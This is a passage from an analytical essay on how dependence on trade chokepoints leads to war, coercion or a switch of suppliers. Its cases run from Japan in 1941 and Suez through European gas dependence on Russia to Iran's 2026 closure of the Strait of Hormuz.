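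The two explanations also overlap, because one reason Japan wanted an empire was to stop depending on the United States. American control over Japan's oil supply encouraged expansion for years before the cutoff helped bring on the war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) criticise Copeland for not explaining where expectations of trade come from. Japan's expectations came largely from the American response to its own conquests, so Copeland's theory needs the rival account to explain them.

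### Suez, 1956

In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government and French investors owned most of the company, and Britain and France went to war that autumn to take the canal back. Yet the canal had stayed open to their ships until then. When the company's foreign pilots walked out in September, Egypt found enough replacements to keep traffic moving.

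Britain and France feared what Nasser might do later. Roughly two-thirds of Western Europe's oil came through the canal, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, did not want a hostile leader to be able to stop it. Egypt had already barred Israeli ships, so a selective closure was plausible. Both governments also had reasons for war that had little to do with shipping. The French believed that Nasser was helping the rebels in Algeria, and Eden thought he was undermining Britain throughout the Middle East. *Down But Not Out*, a thesis on the crisis, identifies oil and Soviet influence as the main concerns of both British and American leaders.

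Britain and France wanted an international body to run the canal, which would have required Egypt to give up control of its own territory. After talks failed, they secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt so they could intervene on the pretext of separating the two armies. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French forces followed two days later.

Egypt responded to the attack by sinking ships in the canal, which stayed shut until April 1957. The attack therefore caused the closure it was supposed to prevent. Copeland's theory fits Britain's motive reasonably well, since Britain attacked because it expected to lose access, while its actual access was still normal. But the theory doesn't show that this expectation was justified. Egypt's promise in 1957 to respect the 1888 convention suggests that Britain could have lived with Egyptian control, although Nasser might have behaved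 differently if Egypt hadn't been attacked.

Britain had overlooked its dependence on the United States. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* points out that Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, but speculators bet against the pound. To hold the pound's fixed value, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its dollar reserves. eoinaldo's *A War on Two Fronts* reports that the reserves fell by $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. The chancellor, Harold Macmillan, asked Washington and the International Monetary Fund for help, and both turned him down.

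Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, before its troops had taken the whole canal, and France couldn't easily carry on alone. By December Britain was in real danger of having to devalue the pound or let it float. The United States only had to refuse a loan while Britain's reserves drained away, and make clear that Britain would have to leave Egypt to get one. In the same few months that it fought Egypt, which controlled the canal, Britain gave in to the United States, which controlled a financial chokepoint.

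### The Straits of Tiran, 1967

The Straits of Tiran join the Red Sea to the Gulf of Aqaba, where Israel has its southern port, Eilat. Before the 1956 war, Egypt used shore guns to keep Israeli ships out, and the straits reopened to Israel in 1957. That year Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, told the United Nations that her government would treat armed interference with its ships there as an attack that gave it the right to defend itself. A newspaper report from May 1967, *Israeli P.M.'s Stand*, reprints the warning.

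This reverses the usual arrangement, because the dependent party was threatening war to deter the controller from closing the chokepoint. The threat worked for ten years. Then, in mid-May 1967, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai and told the United Nations force there to leave. On the night of 22 May it closed the straits to Israeli ships and to others carrying strategic goods to Israel. Nasser remembered Israel's warning. In his speech announcing the closure, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces in *Egypt Re-imposes a Blockade on the Straits of Tiran*, he said that Israel was threatening war.

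About 90 percent of Israel's oil came through the straits, according to 20th Century Wars' *Egypt closes the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping*, and COJS's *May 23, 1967 The Six-Day War* names Iran as the main supplier. Israel could still have brought oil around Africa to its Mediterranean ports, though that route was slower and more expensive. It attacked Egypt on 5 June, two weeks after the closure, which was too soon for an oil shortage to have forced it to attack.

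The closure mattered more as a test of Israel's credibility. Israel had said publicly that it would fight over a closure, and if it did nothing, Egypt and its allies might doubt its other warnings. Its prime minister, Levi Eshkol, first sought foreign help and said that support for free passage was widespread. But Rostow, in his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, had promised Israel's ambassador only that Washington would consult at once about ways to keep the gulf open. A plan for foreign warships to escort vessels through the straits was never carried out.

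The Egyptian army in Sinai was the more immediate danger. Israel relied on reservists and couldn't keep them mobilised for long, because calling them up took so many people away from their jobs. Egypt might attack if Israel sent them home, or strike Israel's airfields first if Israel waited. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May, which raised the prospect of a war on two fronts. Such conditions give a government reason to attack pre-emptively, and they would have existed even if the straits had stayed open.

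Two earlier episodes roughly separate the effect of closing the straits from the effect of moving troops. In February 1960 Egypt sent troops into Sinai but left the straits open and the United Nations force in place. Israel mobilised quietly, the Egyptians withdrew, and there was no war. In the early 1950s Egypt kept the straits closed without massing an army for an attack, and Israel tolerated the closure for years before joining the 1956 invasion. Neither a closure nor a troop movement alone led promptly to war. In 1967 Egypt did both, and the closure also convinced many Israelis that the troops were there to fight.

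The comparison doesn't show how much the troop movements and the closure each contributed, because the departure of the United Nations force and the pact with Jordan also changed the situation. The troop movements are probably the better explanation for Israel's hurry, while the closure explains why its leaders saw no acceptable way to back down.

### The Arab oil embargo, 1973–74

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers began cutting output and stopped shipping oil to the United States. They wanted Washington to make Israel withdraw from the land it had occupied in 1967.

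The State Department's *Actions in the Event of an Arab Oil Embargo* (1973) had already estimated the effects. Western Europe got two-thirds of its oil from Arab countries and had stocks for up to two and a half months. Japan got half and had about a month's supply. The United States got less than 10 percent. The paper found drawbacks in every economic reprisal it considered. Freezing Arab bank accounts might discourage producers from pumping more oil later, for example, and withdrawing Western technicians would cut production further.

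Some American leaders also talked about using force. In late October the White House chief of staff told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had spoken of putting troops into important countries to get oil. Kissinger replied, "He is insane," according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Schlesinger kept pressing the idea with allies and asked the British ambassador why Britain had not finished the job at Suez.

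By 21 November, Kissinger was publicly warning of countermeasures if the pressure continued "unreasonably and indefinitely". The Saudi oil minister replied that the Arabs might respond to countermeasures by cutting production by 80 percent instead of 25, TIME's *Energy* reported. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister complained that the warning had made the embargo harder to lift.

British intelligence took the possibility of an invasion seriously. In a report from that December, it judged that seizing oilfields was the option uppermost in American minds (CBS News, *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?*), but it expected this only if the embargo tightened or the ceasefire with Israel collapsed (HeraldNet, *U.S. considered seizing Mideast oil fields*, 2003). American records suggest planning didn't get very far. McFarland (2012), in *FRUS Reviews No. 19*, finds no sign in the published documents that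 a military proposal ever reached President Nixon, though officials have blacked out part of one relevant paper. Those documents are better evidence of what Washington decided than the impressions of British officials who had listened to Schlesinger.

The most obvious reason for restraint is that the United States could do without the oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975) calculated that another Arab embargo would leave the country 5 percent short, and that ordinary conservation could cover the gap. Some tankers also evaded the embargo by using false papers to reach American ports. Japan and the countries of Western Europe were the ones in real danger, but they had far less military power and preferred to make their own arrangements with the Arab states.

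Invasion was also a poor way to get oil. The Congressional researchers wrote that the United States would have to capture the wells and pipelines intact, guard them for months or years, repair the damage, run everything without local workers, and protect the tankers on their way home. Saboteurs could damage the wells and pipelines before American troops arrived. The occupation would tie down two to four divisions, and the Soviet Union might intervene. The researchers also noted that the United States had itself condemned Japan for using force to escape the embargo of 1941.

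These problems would have mattered less if the embargo had looked permanent. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records that Schlesinger brought up using the Marines at a meeting on 29 November. Kissinger said they needed a plan before moving any troops. He had just seen King Faisal and thought the Saudis were looking for a way out. Unlike Japan's leaders, who expected to run out of oil and face further demands, he could expect the supply to return within months.

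The United States could also accept the terms for getting the oil back. Kissinger wanted the Arabs to lift the embargo before he made progress on a settlement, but the actual order was closer to the reverse. He negotiated an Israeli pullback in Sinai in January 1974, then sought another on the Golan Heights. The administration even discussed with Saudi Arabia how Nixon's State of the Union address should describe the Sinai agreement. The embargo ended in March. Washington insisted throughout that it would not give in to pressure, but its actions look a good deal like partial compliance. It did not have to give up any territory of its own, and Kissinger had wanted to lead the peace negotiations anyway.

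### The cases that nobody remembers

Three of these four cases ended in war, but we can't use them to estimate how often closures lead to war. People write books about Pearl Harbor and Suez, but there are few records of cases where the dependent party quietly complied.

Suppose 500 governments each depend on a chokepoint whose closure could ruin them. In 450 cases the controller never closes it, and there is no war. In the other 50 the controller closes it, and 45 of the governments give way, wait or find another supplier, while five attack. The risk of war is 10 percent after a closure and 1 percent across all the dependent governments. A historian who studied only the five wars could not tell whether 10 percent of closures led to war or all of them did, because every war would follow a closure in either case.

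Fordham makes a similar objection to Copeland's book. Copeland tried to avoid the problem by examining the years before each crisis as well as the crisis itself, to see whether tension rose as expectations of trade fell. But all those years ended in a crisis or a war. Fordham's example of an omitted case is Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If growing trade helped keep them at peace, a study confined to conflicts would miss it and make trade look more dangerous than it is.

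Depending on trade looks less dangerous in research that includes the peaceful years. Most modern studies of pairs of trading countries find that trade modestly discourages war between them, according to *Desperate Measures* (2020), although scholars dispute this, partly because countries at war often keep trading with each other. Like the averages for sanctions, these findings mostly concern goods that a country can buy elsewhere, so they can't show what share of countries would fight over a supply they could not replace. The documents from 1941 and 1973 are more useful for tracing how particular people weighed their remaining oil, the demands on them and the chance that supplies would return.

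## Why do dependent parties more often look for another supplier than attack?

A government that loses a supply can look for a substitute instead of conceding or fighting. In an essay on responses to economic coercion, Turner Ruggi calls a move to another supplier "transition" and considers it the strongest response in the long run. It is also open to more governments, because almost any buyer can look for another seller, while a government needs a strong army to seize a chokepoint and a chokepoint of its own to retaliate.

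Suppose the controller closes the strait to the port city for good. As before, permanent access is worth 600, and a war would cost 100 and give the city an even chance of winning it, so attacking is worth 200. The city could instead spend 80 on a road that recovers 50 of the 60 it loses each year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the road is worth 500 on the day it opens. If it opens in two years, it is worth 325 today after subtracting the building cost. If it opens in five years, it is worth 215, which is still more than the value of attacking. If it takes six years, it is worth 186, so the city attacks.

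The road is worse than the strait, but the city still prefers it to a war if it opens soon enough. Four things largely determine how soon a real substitute is available.

Stocks can cover the gap until new supplies arrive, but only if the party doesn't need them for something else. Japan's oil stocks in 1941 were also the fuel its fleet would burn in a war, so waiting used up the oil it needed to attack. Other sellers must also have spare capacity or be willing to drop existing customers for a higher price. The time needed to build new infrastructure varies widely. Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it opened a floating one that December. Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea, took six years from announcement to first delivery.

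The choice also depends on whether the goods can come from somewhere else. A pipeline delivers gas only where it leads, while a tanker can take LNG to any port with a terminal. For this reason, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026), which phases out Russian gas, gives holders of long-term pipeline contracts more time than holders of LNG contracts.

### Why countries build too much at home

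A country that expects coercion may start building an alternative before anyone threatens it. This is why every country in the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model ends up cutting its ties with the dominant power's financial services.

The dominant power would take everything that access to its payment system is worth, so a government can improve its position only by improving its domestic system. Each payment through the foreign system is one fewer through the domestic system, which works less well with fewer users. The government's best policy is therefore to ban the foreign system and subsidise the domestic one. If the dominant power could not coerce anyone, the same government would not tax the foreign system at all.

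Countries decouple completely in the version of the paper's model that assumes the dominant power takes the entire gain. In the more general version, they move away from the dominant power but may keep some ties. They still tend to go too far, because each ignores the harm its departure does to the others.

Suppose ten ports use the same strait, and each considers switching half its goods to road. The switch makes a port safer, which is worth 5 a year to it after costs. But it also reduces traffic, so ships call less often and each of the other nine ports loses 1 a year. Every port switches because it considers only its own gain. Each then gains 5 from its own switch and loses 9 from the others', leaving it 4 a year worse off than if none had switched.

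A country rarely needs to go that far to be safe. Because a controller's power depends so heavily on the last few percent of supply, the first alternative supplier is worth much more to a buyer than the fifth. Lithuania, which bought all its gas from Russia, leased a floating LNG terminal. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, cut its price to Lithuania by about a fifth a few months before the terminal arrived in 2014.

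### Russia's way around Ukraine

In the gas trade with Western Europe, Russia was a dependent party as well as a controller, because most of the pipelines that carried its gas were in Ukraine. Before Nord Stream opened, Ukraine carried 75 percent of the Russian gas bound for the EU and Belarus carried the rest, according to Hubert's *Gas Pipelines and Power* (2023).

In January 2006, Russia and Ukraine couldn't agree on a price for the gas Ukraine bought for its own use. Russia cut deliveries by the amount meant for Ukraine, and Ukraine took gas from the transit pipelines. Russia soon gave way under pressure from Western buyers, who questioned its reliability. Three years later, a dispute over debts, prices and transit fees stopped all gas deliveries through Ukraine for two weeks. The stoppage affected 18 EU countries. Some received no gas for nearly all that time and had to turn off the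 heating in schools and factories.

The EU's phase-out law cites both episodes as evidence that Russia exploited Europe's dependence. Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*, treat them as disputes between two countries that could each block the trade. Their account better explains why Russia gave way so quickly in 2006.

Russia itself depended on transit countries to carry its gas to Europe. After a similar dispute with Belarus in 2004, it set out to avoid them altogether, and in late 2005 a German-Russian consortium announced Nord Stream, a pipeline that would run directly to Germany.

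Hubert and Ikonnikova estimate how such a pipeline changes each country's share of the profit from the trade. With existing pipelines, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus together earn the full profit. Russia and Ukraine could earn 92 percent of it without Belarus, while Russia and Belarus could earn 51 percent without Ukraine. Ukraine and Belarus could earn nothing without Russia, which supplies the gas.

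They divide the profit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It lines up the countries in every possible order, credits each with what it adds on joining, and averages the results. Russia adds nothing if it comes first, 92 if it joins Ukraine alone, 51 if it joins Belarus alone, and 100 if it comes last. Three countries have six possible orders, so Russia's share is

(0 + 0 + 92 + 51 + 100 + 100) / 6 ≈ 57

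With Nord Stream, Russia could earn 57 percent of the full profit alone and 72 percent with Belarus. Its share becomes

(57 + 57 + 92 + 72 + 100 + 100) / 6 ≈ 80

The table gives Hubert and Ikonnikova's estimates, in percent. The small remainders go to countries such as Poland that new routes would cross.

| Pipelines available | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ones only | 57.1 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
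| Existing, plus a land route around Ukraine | 59.2 | 23.5 | 13.2 |
| Existing, plus Nord Stream | 79.7 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| All proposed routes, at once | 82.4 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| All proposed routes, after four years | 74.5 | 16.8 | 6.5 |

The land route through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia would do little for Russia because those countries would take three-quarters of what Ukraine lost. Nord Stream was by far the most expensive option, but Russia would not have to share the pipeline's benefits with a transit country.

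In the model, Russia gains this advantage without building a new pipeline, because existing routes are cheaper as long as everyone cooperates. But the option to build is worth less the longer construction takes. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a four-year delay cuts Russia's share from 82.4 to 74.5 percent, and by the same method a ten-year delay would cut it to about 67 percent.

Hubert and Ikonnikova checked the model against the transit fees and gas prices that Ukraine and Belarus had negotiated around 2001, and found that it predicted the two countries' shares surprisingly well. They call this evidence somewhat speculative because they had to guess what the two would have paid if no Russian gas had gone west.

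Substitution can also make an attack more attractive. If Ukraine blocked transit, Russia stood to lose 49 percent of the profit with the existing pipelines but 28 percent with Nord Stream, so the new route removed part of the penalty for attacking Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea less than three years after Nord Stream opened, and invaded the rest of Ukraine a few months after finishing a second pair of pipes, Nord Stream 2. The timing suggests a link but proves little, and Russian gas kept crossing Ukraine through almost three years of full-scale war, until the transit contract expired at the end of 2024.

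### The cuts of 2021 and 2022

Russia began restricting Europe's gas supply before the invasion. Gazprom sold less gas at European trading hubs and left the large storage sites it controlled in the EU unusually empty. When a supplier controls a buyer's storage, stocks may be low when the buyer needs them.

In March 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles for its gas. Over the next few months it stopped deliveries to Poland, Bulgaria, Finland, and companies in the Netherlands and Denmark that refused. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream in June, blaming a missing turbine, and shut the pipeline down around the end of August. In September, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes, so Russia could no longer restore supply by that route.

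Gas prices in the EU rose to as much as eight times the average of previous years. The formula behind the power measure gives a much smaller effect. If buyers switch easily between suppliers (s = 6), losing a 45 percent share raises the cost of foreign supplies by 13 percent. But the formula leaves out the first months, when Europe had to fill its gas storage before winter and had too few terminals and pipelines in the right places.

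The Parliament and Council say that 11 member states declared an energy crisis level. Governments set aside hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and firms. Europe also shifted some of the burden by outbidding poorer buyers of LNG such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, which suffered power cuts.

Even so, Europe replaced most of the gas within two years. It bought more LNG, much of it American, and more pipeline gas from Norway. It also used less gas. The EU credits its energy plan with cutting yearly gas imports by more than 60 billion cubic metres between 2022 and 2024. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell as follows.

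| Year | Russia's share (percent, approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 |
| 2022 | 24 |
| 2023 | 15 |
| 2024 | 19 |
| 2025 | 12 |
| November 2026 | 10 |

Kommersant's *ЕК* (2026) gives the same starting level and the same figures for 2024 and 2026. The 2025 figure comes from the EU Council, as reported in HeadTopics' *EU-Gassanktionen 2027*, and the 2022 and 2023 figures are European Commission estimates. The counts differ slightly, so a change of a point or two means little.

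Russia profited from the cuts at first, because high prices more than made up for the gas it withheld. But the fields that supplied Europe had no pipeline to China, and Gazprom could not sell most of the lost volume to anyone else. It reported a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Because gas is hard to ship, the cuts have hurt Gazprom for much longer than the winter or two they hurt Europe.

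Europe's replacement of Russian gas shows how quickly a rich buyer can adapt when force is out of the question. Russia has nuclear weapons, and no army could have captured the Siberian gas fields and kept the pipelines working. The case therefore doesn't show that European governments weighed an attack and rejected it.

### What Russia got in return

Russia's clearest political gain from gas came in April 2010, when Ukraine extended Russia's lease on the naval base at Sevastopol by 25 years in exchange for cheaper gas. Four years later, Russia used forces based there to take Crimea. Fearon had warned about this kind of concession, one that helps the other side in a later war.

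The EU conceded much less. Several large buyers, including companies in Germany, Italy and Austria, opened accounts at a Russian bank that changed their euros into roubles. In July 2022, Canada waived its sanctions at Germany's request so that a repaired Nord Stream turbine could go back to Russia. Gazprom then found fault with the paperwork and halved the flow again. Europe then had little reason to think further concessions would bring the gas back.

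Europe's dependence protected Russia's gas income for a time. In 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas, and Germany argued against an immediate gas embargo.

It is harder to tell whether the threat slowed military aid to Ukraine. Within days of the invasion, while Russian gas was still arriving, Germany dropped its refusal to send weapons. It did not agree to send its own battle tanks until January 2023, months after Nord Stream had closed. That timing is consistent with Germany feeling freer to act once it had no Russian gas left to lose. But German leaders had said they were cautious mainly because of the danger of a wider war, and they were also waiting for the United States to send tanks.

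Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of gas dependence either. Poland refused to pay for Russian gas in roubles, lost its supply and became one of Ukraine's most generous supporters, while Hungary kept its gas and sent no weapons. Hungary may have withheld weapons to protect its gas supply, or each government's attitude to Russia may explain both its gas policy and its arms policy. The evidence suggests that dependence delayed measures against Russian gas itself, but it doesn't show that the threat of a cutoff held back much aid to Ukraine.

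### A ban meant to outlast the war

EU law now requires Europe to replace Russian gas. Imports have been banned since 18 March 2026, with exceptions for older contracts. The exceptions for short-term contracts ended in April for LNG and in June for pipeline gas. Long-term contracts may run until 1 January 2027 for LNG and 30 September 2027 for pipeline gas, according to Arendt's *EU adopts Regulation to phase out Russian gas and oil imports*. The pipeline deadline can be extended to 1 November 2027 if countries miss their storage targets. In an emergency, the Commission can suspend the ban for four weeks at a time, but only for short-term purchases.

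Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, told Euronews in November 2026 that the ban would stay even if Russia and Ukraine made peace. Unlike sanctions, which expire unless governments renew them every six months, the law does not need renewal. The American government may want Europe to buy Russian gas again. According to TRT Haber's *AB'nin Rus gazından çıkış sürecinde ABD'ye bağımlılık riski büyüyor*, The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Donald Trump's envoys had proposed selling it to Europe through an American intermediary.

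A permanent ban assures anyone who builds a terminal or a wind farm that cheap Russian gas won't return and ruin the investment. But it also gives up some of Europe's leverage over Russia. Europe is a chokepoint for Yamal LNG, Russia's Arctic project, because winter ice makes the route to Asia long and difficult. Newmoney's *Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that the EU took 81 percent of the project's deliveries in the first ten months of 2026. A promise to resume buying after a peace settlement would give Russia a reason to settle. If Russia expects to lose the market whatever it does, the ban can't influence its choices, though it can still reduce its income.

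The phase-out is also far from complete. The EU spent about €8.7 billion on Russian LNG between January and October 2026, 21 percent more than the estimated total for all of 2025. The volume from Yamal rose by only 6.3 percent, so higher prices account for much of the increase. European gas prices had almost tripled since February, largely because of the war with Iran, and briefly passed €100 per megawatt-hour in late October, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot*. Gas storage was less than 70 percent full, compared with about 90 percent in earlier years.

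The Commission had expected a gradual phase-out to have little effect on prices. In TASS's *Gas prices in Europe to continue growing after rejecting Russian LNG*, a Gazprom official predicted that prices would climb further once the LNG ban took full effect. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but losing the region's second-largest LNG supplier during a shortage could well raise prices.

### Japan and the rare earths

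Switching suppliers can take much longer when the new supplier has to build a mine and a processing plant, as Japan found after a dispute with China in 2010. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. China's rare earth shipments to Japan then stalled for about two months. China denied ordering a halt, and analysts still dispute how complete it was.

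Japan released the captain within weeks of the collision, soon after reports of the stoppage appeared. Drezner credits China with a success here, though Beijing was applying other kinds of pressure at the same time. After complying, Japan looked for substitutes. Its government paid for stockpiles, recycling, and research into products that need fewer rare earths. In 2011 a state agency and a trading company invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining firm, in return for a long-term supply.

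China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent at the time of the dispute to about 60 percent a decade later. Europe cut its dependence on Russian gas by the same 30 percentage points in two years. Japan still relied almost entirely on China for some of the heavier rare earths, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. The overall share therefore makes Japan look safer than it was, because a car factory that lacks one metal can't use more of another instead.

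### Trading one supplier for another

A buyer that changes suppliers may only become dependent on someone else. Ruggi warns that moving production to friendly countries solves the problem only as long as they stay friendly. A new pipeline can also give power to the country it crosses. Nabucco, a pipeline project that its backers later abandoned, would have brought gas to Europe from the Middle East and Central Asia. Hubert and Cobanli (2023) estimate that it could have greatly reduced Russia's power, but that most of the benefit would have gone to Turkey, which the pipeline had to cross, and that the EU's gain would have been negligible.

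Europe has replaced much of its Russian gas with American LNG. The United States supplied 57 percent of the EU's LNG imports in 2025, 62 percent in 2026 up to the autumn, and about 70 percent between August and October. These figures come from Ana Maria Jaller-Makarewicz of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, whom TRT Haber interviewed. She calculates that the share could reach about 75 percent in 2027 if American gas replaces all Russian LNG, and more if Qatari supplies remain disrupted.

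These are shares of LNG only, which makes up roughly half of the EU's gas imports, so a 62 percent share of LNG is about 30 percent of all imported gas. Russia once supplied 45 percent. The new dependence is also easier to escape, because many private companies sell American LNG and a terminal built for their tankers can also receive gas from Australia or Nigeria. When prices in Europe rose above those in Asia in 2026, four American cargoes were diverted to Europe.

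But tankers can also divert to other buyers, and an import terminal is little help if the rest of the world has no gas to spare. An American government could use importers' dependence as leverage by restricting exports, although this would hurt its own gas industry.

Suppliers may already have some influence over European rules. In November 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay requirements on methane emissions from imported fuels until 2029, after heavy lobbying by the United States and other exporters. Berliner Zeitung connects the delay with Europe's need to replace Russian gas. German importers had also complained that the rules made it hard to sign LNG contracts, so negotiators might have made the same choice without foreign pressure.

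## What did the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz show?

The war that drove up European gas prices in 2026 also tested Iran's threat to close the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian officials had long warned that they might close it if anyone attacked their country, as Responsible Statecraft points out, and they had also threatened to do so over lesser disputes.

### Threats that Iran had not carried out

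During Iran's war with Iraq, American warships escorted tankers through the strait, and in 1987 American forces fired on Iranians laying mines in the Gulf, killing four. In December 2011 Iran's vice-president warned of a closure during a dispute over sanctions. Western governments sent warships, the European Union banned Iranian oil anyway, and the strait stayed open. Iran repeated the threat in April 2019, after Donald Trump ended the waivers that had let some countries keep buying its oil, according to Ferragamo's *The Strait of Hormuz*. Tankers kept moving even when Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025.

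By early 2026 a government could conclude from this record that Iran was bluffing. In February, as talks on its nuclear programme failed, Iran briefly closed part of the strait as a warning. It also tripled its oil exports for several days, apparently to get the oil out before any fighting. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff told Trump that an attack could lead Iran to close the strait. He replied that Iran would probably give in first, and that if it didn't, the military could reopen the strait.

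The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

### From the closure to the June truce

Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guard was radioing ships that none could pass. Traffic fell by about 70 percent, and after attacks on several tankers it fell almost to nothing. Iran didn't have to hit every ship, because from 5 March insurers withdrew cover that shipowners need, and so most owners stayed away from a strait that was still legally open. Brent crude passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126. Ferragamo cites an estimate by the energy consultancy Rapidan that the disruption was three times as large as the Arab embargo of 1973.

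Iran let some ships through. Indian gas carriers were among the few to pass early in the crisis, and Iran signalled that Japanese-linked ships could follow, according to New Lines Magazine's *Why Iran Doesn’t Need a Navy To Threaten Global Energy*. Seven stranded Malaysian ships got out in April. Iran also promised safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors.

Iran also began to charge for passage. The Hoover Institution cites reports of demands for more than $1 million a ship. A very large tanker carries about 2 million barrels, so a $1 million fee adds about 50 cents a barrel, far less than the closure had added to the price of oil. The head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company objected to the principle, calling it "coercion." In May Iran set up the Persian Gulf Strait Authority to issue permits, partly, it said, because swindlers were selling fake ones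 for cryptocurrency.

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April that was supposed to reopen the strait, but only a few ships a day crossed. After talks in Islamabad failed, the US Navy began stopping ships on their way to or from Iranian ports on 13 April. Four days later, Iran announced that merchant ships could pass. The United States kept its blockade, and Iran closed the strait again the next day.

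On 4 May the US Navy started escorting merchant ships out of the Gulf. Iran responded with missiles and drones, and Trump paused the operation two days later, citing progress in negotiations. No major commercial ship crossed the strait in the 24 hours to the morning of 7 May, according to ship-tracking data in *No ships pass through Strait of Hormuz in last 24 hours* (Avcioglu, 2026).

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June to end the war and both blockades. Fighting was to stop for sixty days while negotiators discussed Iran's nuclear programme and the armed groups it supports. Washington lifted sanctions on Iranian oil exports. Over the next three weeks, an average of 34 commodity carriers crossed the strait each day, with a peak of 59 on 24 June (Avcioglu, 2026, *Hormuz traffic nearly halts as renewed US-Iran strikes rattle energy shipping*).

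The truce did not settle who would decide which route ships took. In late June a maritime centre overseen by the US Navy announced a wider route near Oman, away from the lanes Iran had approved. Iran attacked ships that used unapproved routes. It also said it had closed the strait again because Israel was still bombing southern Lebanon. The Americans bombed Iranian positions and restored the oil sanctions, and on 8 July the truce collapsed. Iran declared another closure on 12 July, and the American blockade resumed two days later. Trump announced he would charge a 20 percent toll on cargo. At an oil price of $88 a barrel, that would be about $35 million for a very large tanker, many times what Iran had reportedly demanded.

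### Oman, and the position in December

Iran then tried to arrange joint management of the strait with Oman, on the opposite shore. AFP's *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management* (2026) reported on 26 July that Iran said the talks had made progress. Three weeks later, The National's *Iran and Oman near Strait of Hormuz deal* (2026) reported that Trump had warned the Omani government. On 25 August the two countries said they had discussed a temporary shipping corridor and agreed to remove mines. Economists at the bank ING doubted that a deal would restore normal oil flows while the American blockade and sanctions continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Gulf ship traffic via Strait of Hormuz hovers below 10-day average* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was still consulting Oman's sultan in mid-November.

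Araghchi said on 21 November that reopening the strait was "not difficult" if Washington accepted Iran's conditions (Anews' *Iran says reopening Hormuz ‘not difficult’ if US accepts Tehran’s conditions* (2026)). The seven conditions include an end to the blockade and sanctions and the release of frozen Iranian assets. On 1 December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement. The same day Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop everyone else's Gulf oil exports, whether the oil was on a ship, at a dock or in a pipeline. Qatar, a mediator, said messages were still passing between the parties (IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*).

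### An empty strait that carried millions of barrels

Counts of traffic through the strait at the end of November differed widely. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a tracking site that recorded 5.4 crossings a day, compared with 84.8 before the crisis. The site counts only ships that broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and crews who fear an attack switch the transponder off. Between 22 and 25 November, trackers recorded just three commercial ships crossing without help, while the US Navy counted 128 crossings that it had assisted, according to Khaleej Times.

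Oil export trackers count some cargo that never enters the strait. Oman's oil ports lie outside it, and some Saudi and Emirati oil goes around it by pipeline. The tracking firm Vortexa estimates that seven Gulf countries loaded 19.4 million barrels a day of crude and refined products in October, down from 22.3 million before the war.

A small number of ships can also carry a lot of oil. According to IBTimes UK, Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, two-thirds of it through the strait in convoys under American protection. Those convoys carried about 8.7 million barrels a day, enough to fill four or five very large tankers. Other traffic recovered much less. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports that total vessel traffic in mid-November was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level.

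Exports dipped in November, but estimates of the drop differ. The table shows the Kpler and Vortexa estimates from Ghaddar and Adomaitis's *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*. Bloomberg tracked four large exporters, and Oilreview's *Завантаження нафти в Перській затоці скоротилося на 28% у листопаді* (2026) reports the estimate from the shipping journal Lloyd's List.

| Tracker | What it counts | Change in November |
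|---|---|---|
| Kpler | Middle Eastern crude and condensate (a very light oil) | down about 3 percent |
| Vortexa | crude, condensate and refined products from seven countries | down about 5 percent |
| Bloomberg | oil exports from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait | down more than 9 percent |
| Lloyd's List | crude loadings | down 28 percent from October's peak |

Exports were nearly a fifth below their pre-war level, not their October level. The Lloyd's List figure is the outlier, perhaps because it is measured from a peak and was published before the month ended. Early estimates also tend to miss tankers that hide their movements, and Vortexa expects its own gap to narrow as it finds more November cargoes.

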